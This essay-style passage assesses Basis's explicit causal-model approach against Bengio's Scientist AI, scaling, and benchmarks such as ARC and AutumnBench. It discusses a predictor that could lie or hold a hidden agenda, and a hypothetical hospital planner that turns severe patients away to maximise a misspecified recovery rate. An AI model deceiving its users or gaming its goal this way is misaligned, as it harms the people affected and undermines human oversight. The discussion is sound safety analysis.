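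Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, looks for a guarantee in how a system learns. He founded the nonprofit LawZero on the design principle that a system can understand the world without preferring that it turn out one way or another. Its Scientist AI would be a predictor with no goals of its own. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio says people could trust such a system when it expresses high confidence, because it might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie.

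In July 2026, LawZero announced a mathematical safety case for this design in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. To cause harm deliberately, a predictor would have to distort its answers in a coordinated way across many questions. LawZero argues that such coordination is rare among the networks that training starts from, that training does not directly reward it, and that the pressure to be accurate penalizes it.

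If the argument holds, people could trust the predictor without being able to read its inner workings, which is the main contrast with Basis. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the approach only requires changing the training objective and how the data is processed. He now also believes that the predictor could become a capable agent and keep its guarantees. In notes to an interview recorded in April 2026, Wiblin reports that critics doubt the guarantees would be so solid in practice, and fear the system would arrive too late to matter. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* makes the stronger objection that the system would suffer the same alignment failures as AI agents. Basis doesn't try to keep goals out. It wants machines to make decisions, among other things, and Project MARA is explicitly about building agents.

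### Readable systems with bad goals

A system that people can inspect can still have a bad goal. Suppose a planning system uses the full hospital program, and managers tell it to maximise the recovery rate among admitted patients. If the hospital admits and treats everyone, 70% recover. If it admits and treats only mild cases, 90% do, so the system would turn severe patients away. If those patients then recover at the same rate as untreated ones, 60 of every 100 patients recover overall, ten fewer than before. Patients would be worse off even if the causal model was accurate and the calculation correct.

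Basis could reply that people can read the goal too. A doctor who saw the words "among admitted patients" could object before the hospital adopted the plan. This is an advantage over a network that learned an unknown goal in training, but it helps only if the reader anticipates the problem and wants to prevent it.

Barak argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment. He points out that people already use specifications, regulations and contracts to control companies and software they don't completely understand, whereas the usual case for interpretability is that people can't make a system safe unless they understand it. He wants AI systems to follow detailed specifications reliably, and to fill any gaps as an ordinary reasonable person would. He grants that nobody yet knows how to achieve this, that interpretability may turn out to be necessary, and that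 someone could write a specification for doing as much harm as possible.

He partly agrees with Basis. He writes that trust in AI will require "legibility in their decisions", and notes that engineers make complex programs safe by writing a specification for each component. The NeuroAI contributors want to check their modules in much the same way. But he disagrees with the claim that safety depends on understanding the whole system.

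### More capable software, open to everyone

Software that reasons better is also more powerful. The NeuroAI contributors say they want systems that are "qualitatively safer and more capable" than today's. Mineault and colleagues say they prefer proposals that improve safety without drastically increasing capability. But the chapter's evaluation covers costs, engineering difficulties and the hoped-for safety gains, and does not discuss how much more capable the resulting machines would be.

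The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks the power of advanced AI is the fundamental danger, whether or not people control it. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that superintelligent AI would make dangerous technologies easier to create, and that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. From this point of view, it is alarming that Basis's founders want any group to be able to apply all the world's knowledge to any decision, because an attacker can, for example, read a causal model of how a disease spreads as easily as a health ministry can.

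One reply is that safety and capability can't be fully separated. Barak describes safety and alignment as capabilities themselves. Some defenders of alignment research also argue that companies and countries will race to build advanced AI anyway, so slowing safety work would only make the outcome worse. That argument fits a safety team at a large laboratory better than Basis, which proposes a new route to general reasoning. Basis's existing software probably adds very little danger, since it mostly helps people estimate the effects of things like drugs and policies. The objection would become serious if the founders turned out to be right about how general their methods are.

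Open release makes misuse harder to control, because Basis can't recall code that people have already copied. Barak argues that for truly dangerous uses, detecting misuse matters more than getting a model to refuse. He suggests checking who customers are and investigating suspicious requests. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do this, but Basis can't monitor software that people run on their own computers.

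Supporters of openness reply that secrecy has dangers too. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, writes that "safety is error correction" and argues that medicine and aviation progressed because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. The research institute Ai2, in *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), defends publishing training data and code as well as finished models, so that more people can understand how AI systems work.

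These are good arguments for keeping ChiRho open. A mistake in its counterfactual code could mislead users, and outsiders are more likely to find it if they can read the code. The arguments are weaker for software that could help someone cause a catastrophe, because a person who discovers a dangerous use may exploit it instead of reporting it. Basis could publish its methods and safety tests while withholding a component that proved dangerous, but the founders don't mention such an exception to their open-source commitment.

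## Does the evidence favour explicit models over scaling?

The main alternative to Basis's approach is scaling, which means training larger neural networks on more data with more computing power, and letting them work longer on each question. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for it in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers began by building what they knew about the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress levelled off, and methods that made better use of growing computing power overtook these programs. Sutton concluded that researchers should rely on search and learning, which keep improving as computers get faster, and should stop building their own discoveries into programs.

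Much of Basis's work is on machines that find causal models themselves, so that objection is less serious than it would be if Basis planned to write every model by hand. AutumnSynth searches for a program, and search is one of the two methods Sutton recommends. But people chose the language it searches in. Autumn has built-in objects, clicks and grids because its designers knew the games would need them, and Sutton's history suggests that such choices eventually become a handicap. That history is about performance, so it doesn't settle whether a hospital should give up a little accuracy for a model its doctors can check.

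### Writing a program or predicting the answer

In 2024, researchers from Basis and elsewhere compared the two approaches on ARC, the grid puzzles that the NeuroAI roadmap used as an example. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input.

In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to do this in two ways. In induction, the network writes a program that turns each example input into its output, and a computer runs the program on the new input. In transduction, the network predicts the new output directly. Three of the fourteen authors were at Basis, including Tavares, who supervised the work with Kevin Ellis of Cornell and Yewen Pu of Autodesk.

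The networks solved different puzzles, even though they had the same architecture and trained on the same problems, which the team made by generating variations of Python programs that solve ARC puzzles. Writing programs worked better when a puzzle needed exact computation or combined several concepts, and direct prediction worked better for fuzzier, perceptual concepts. For example, "draw one blue square for every red one" is easy to write as code, while "tidy up the smudged shape" is easy to see but hard to define. Together, the two methods came close to human-level performance.

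Programs also have the advantage that a solver can test them on the example pairs and discard any that get a pair wrong. The solver can't test a directly predicted grid this way, because the examples don't include the answer to the new puzzle.

Other teams got similar results. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the technical report on that year's ARC competition, the best entries that used only one method scored around 40%, and all the top scores came from combining the two methods. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *How Machines Learn to Ignore the Noise* (2025), a podcast interview, Tavares and Ellis also said that the combination works well on ARC. They stressed compositionality, or building big ideas out of small ones, which is powerful but can create an overwhelming number of possible combinations. With 20 building blocks, there are 3.2 million ways to put five in a row.

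This was good evidence for hybrid systems in 2024, but it was never evidence against neural networks, because a neural network wrote the programs. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) also notes that the near-human result was on the original ARC and was obtained with one team's setup and synthetic training data.

Since then, general-purpose models have done very well on harder versions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the original puzzles, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026 in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On ARC-AGI-3, where a player has to discover the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them, ARC Prize gave the model 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models.

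These scores count against the expectation that scaled-up models would stall on abstract reasoning. They are weaker evidence against programs, because they don't show whether a model wrote and tested code to reach its answers. The 30-point difference on ARC-AGI-3 also suggests that the software around a model still matters a great deal, but the scores don't imply that this software has to contain an explicit causal model.

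### Learning the rules by playing

Basis published its own test of this kind in October 2025 and later revised it. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) set out to measure whether an agent understands an environment well enough to use that understanding for something new. They compare such an agent to someone who knows their own kitchen and can therefore judge when a covered pot will be done, notice that the knives are in a different drawer in a rented flat, and plan the steps of a meal.

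Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small worlds, all written in the Autumn language and made of coloured squares. Some resemble Atari games, others simulate things like growing plants or building sandcastles, and one is the strategy game Nim. In an example from the paper, the player moves a sensor around a five-by-five grid to find hidden treasure, and a blue bar gives a noisy reading of the distance to the nearest piece.

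The agent first explores without any goal or reward, for as long as it likes, and can reset the world whenever it wants. It knows what type of test is coming but not the details. There are three tests for each world, making 129 tasks in all:

- **Prediction.** The agent watches a recording in which part of the grid is eventually hidden, and chooses which of six pictures fills the gap in the last frame.
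- **Change detection.** The agent plays a version of the world in which one rule changes partway through, and has to identify when that happened. It gets partial credit for an answer that is too late and normally none for one that is too early.
- **Planning.** The agent has to make part of the grid match a target pattern, this time without resets.

The team tested 517 people and five models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, and Alibaba's Qwen3. The revised paper also gives scores for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. People scored 90.2% overall.

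| Model | Prediction | Change detection | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% | 39.9% |
| o3 | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% | 27.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3 | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% | 15.7% |

The 2025 models did badly. Random guessing on the prediction tasks would get about 17% right, or roughly 7 of 43. Each Gemini model got 11, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

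### How large is the gap with people?

The gap between 90% and 28% partly results from how the team scored people. Twenty people attempted each task, and the "human" score is the 80th percentile of their results. This measure is generous. If five people solve a planning task and fifteen fail, the human score for that task is 100%. Warrier and colleagues chose it because online participants varied a lot, often in effort more than ability, and they wanted the score to represent an average person who was paying attention, which is a reasonable aim.

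Each model, by contrast, had one attempt per task because of the cost. Suppose a model had a 30% chance of solving each task, independently on every attempt. It would score about 30% under the rule for models, but about 76% with twenty attempts under the rule for people. The gain would probably be smaller for real models, which tend to succeed repeatedly on some tasks and fail repeatedly on others. Still, comparing average attempts would measure the gap more accurately.

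Single attempts also make the models hard to rank. On prediction, o3 beat the two Gemini models by only one task. People and models took slightly different tests. People watched a moving picture, while models received the grid as lists of colour names and had no time limit on each step. Changing the wording of the instructions affected the models' scores, but a large gap remained with every wording the team tried.

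### Resets and experiments

The records of how people and models explored are more informative than the totals. People spent about 12.5% of their distinct actions on resets and the same share on waiting, which advances the world one step without input. No model spent more than 7% on the two combined. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset the world in 31 of the 43 environments, whereas people did so at least once in every environment.

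Unlike the models, people also tended to replay much the same moves after a reset, with small variations, as an experimenter would to isolate the effect of one change. On a scale where 1 means an exact replay, people averaged 0.64 and the models between 0.19 and 0.36.

Of the five 2025 models, o3 had the best overall score but the least structured resets, and Claude 4 Sonnet came second despite rarely resetting, so a lack of resets may not explain why models fail. Warrier and colleagues say that resets go along with better performance in people, but that finding out whether resets cause it would take an intervention, such as changing how often an agent resets.

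Waiting may matter as much. In one world, Claude 4 Sonnet pressed the arrow keys and inferred that the left key moves a blue square to the right and the other keys move it to the left. During the test, the square then moved without any key press. Waiting for a few turns at the start would probably have exposed the mistake, just as an untreated group in a medical trial shows what happens without the drug.

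Poor exploration only partly explains the models' failures. People triggered 92.5% of the worlds' rules at least once, and the 2025 models triggered between 69% and 83%. Models did better in worlds where they had triggered more rules, but they failed most of the tests despite triggering most of the rules. Warrier and colleagues report that the models often identified new evidence that contradicted a rule they had inferred, but kept using the rule.

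### Does AutumnBench count against scaling?

Warrier and colleagues ranked the five 2025 models by cost per task, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to o3. Scores rose with cost in 25 of the 43 worlds. The team takes the lack of improvement in the other 18 as a sign of "reasoning limitations beyond scaling".

That conclusion is too strong for this evidence. The five models come from four companies and differ in training, size and design, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of scale. A proper test would give a single model increasing amounts of computing time, or compare larger and smaller versions trained the same way. Price is also a poor stand-in for scale here: in order of cost, the overall scores were 19.9%, 15.7%, 19.4%, 25.6% and 27.5%. Some of the 18 worlds were so easy that a few random actions could solve them, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher.

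The best evidence in the paper that ordinary progress helps is Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 21 points higher than Claude 4 Sonnet on planning and 14 points higher on prediction. Across the six models, AutumnBench scores also closely followed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software (a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means the same order). Six models is a very small sample, but the result suggests that general improvements in coding models would raise AutumnBench scores too.

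Change detection is the exception. Opus 4.6 did slightly worse on it than o3, and scores on it hardly correlated with SWE-bench scores. To notice that a rule has changed, an agent has to compare what it sees with what would have happened under the old rule. Basis's software is designed to answer counterfactual questions of this kind, so the weakness fits the institute's diagnosis better than any other result here.

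The strongest models of late 2026 don't seem to have public AutumnBench scores. They would probably score well above 40%, given that Claude Opus 4.6 already scored 14 points more than Claude 4 Sonnet overall and that GPT-6.2 Astra did so well on ARC-AGI-3. AutumnBench is therefore good evidence of what models could do in 2025, but it doesn't show much about the limits of scaling.

It is weaker still as evidence for Basis's alternative, because none of the agents it reports learned an explicit program. The team did give one agent the true source code of every world. That agent answered questions by running the code up to 10,000 times, and looked at most ten actions ahead when planning, so it can miss a goal that takes fifteen moves to reach even though it knows every rule. Tests of agents that have to learn the code themselves would be better evidence on Basis's thesis, and AutumnBench should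 suit them well, since the correct answer in every world is a fairly short program.

AutumnBench also can't show that explicit models are easier to inspect, because an opaque model that answered every question correctly would get full marks. The benchmark is designed to score only what an agent does, so that people, neural networks and programs can all take the same test.

### Language models that write world models

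The hybrid answer to Sutton is to let a large network write the explicit model. In *Mental Programs in Humans and Machines*, a talk at Harvard, Ellis (2025) sets the target as people's ability to experiment with a new appliance, learn how it works, use it for new purposes and explain it to someone else, all within tens of minutes.

In the usual method, a language model reads a record of what happened in an environment and writes code that might explain it. The system runs the code on the same record and corrects or discards the parts that make wrong predictions. A planner then uses the remaining code to simulate actions before taking them.

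Yichao Liang, one of the Basis researchers behind AutumnBench, has worked on two such systems with Ellis. In *PoE-World* (2025), by Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, a language model writes many small programs, each describing one regularity in an Atari game, and the system learns how much weight to give each program. From only a few observations, far less data than deep-learning world models usually need, it produced models good enough for planning in Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, including on levels it hadn't seen.

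*ExoPredicator* (2025), which Liang wrote with Tavares and others, applies the idea to robots. Many things in a kitchen happen without the robot's help, such as water boiling after someone turns on the kettle. The system learns symbolic descriptions of these processes and how long they take, partly from a language model's suggestions. In five simulated tabletop environments, it planned faster than a range of other methods and could handle new tasks with more objects than it had trained on.

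These results support the claim that explicit models can learn from little data, but they come from simulations and games. A household robot could use such a program only if it could also turn camera images into a reliable list of objects.

Neither approach has clearly won yet. *AutoWorldModel-Bench* tests how well coding agents can improve a world model for several games, and was motivated by the lack of a single recipe that works best in every environment. The hybrid approach, in which a very large network writes the explicit model, is also awkward for Basis. If that is the best way to get such a model, much of the credit belongs to scaling, and other laboratories can do the same with their own networks. Basis could still contribute a language that makes causal assumptions explicit and software for asking what-if questions of the resulting model.

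### Trusting a result without understanding its author

Mathematics is one field where people can trust the results of an opaque system. Large models now find proofs and write them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released that month, with a version for Lean. The conjecture, until then a famous open problem, concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many problems.

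A mathematician can accept the proof without understanding how the model found it, as long as they trust Lean's checker, which is much smaller than the model, and make sure that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. This weakens the case for readable reasoning wherever people can check an answer independently. It also supports part of Basis's view, because the model produces an explicit object that people and machines can examine.

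Causal questions are harder to settle this way, because Lean could check what the hospital program implies but not whether the program describes the hospital correctly.
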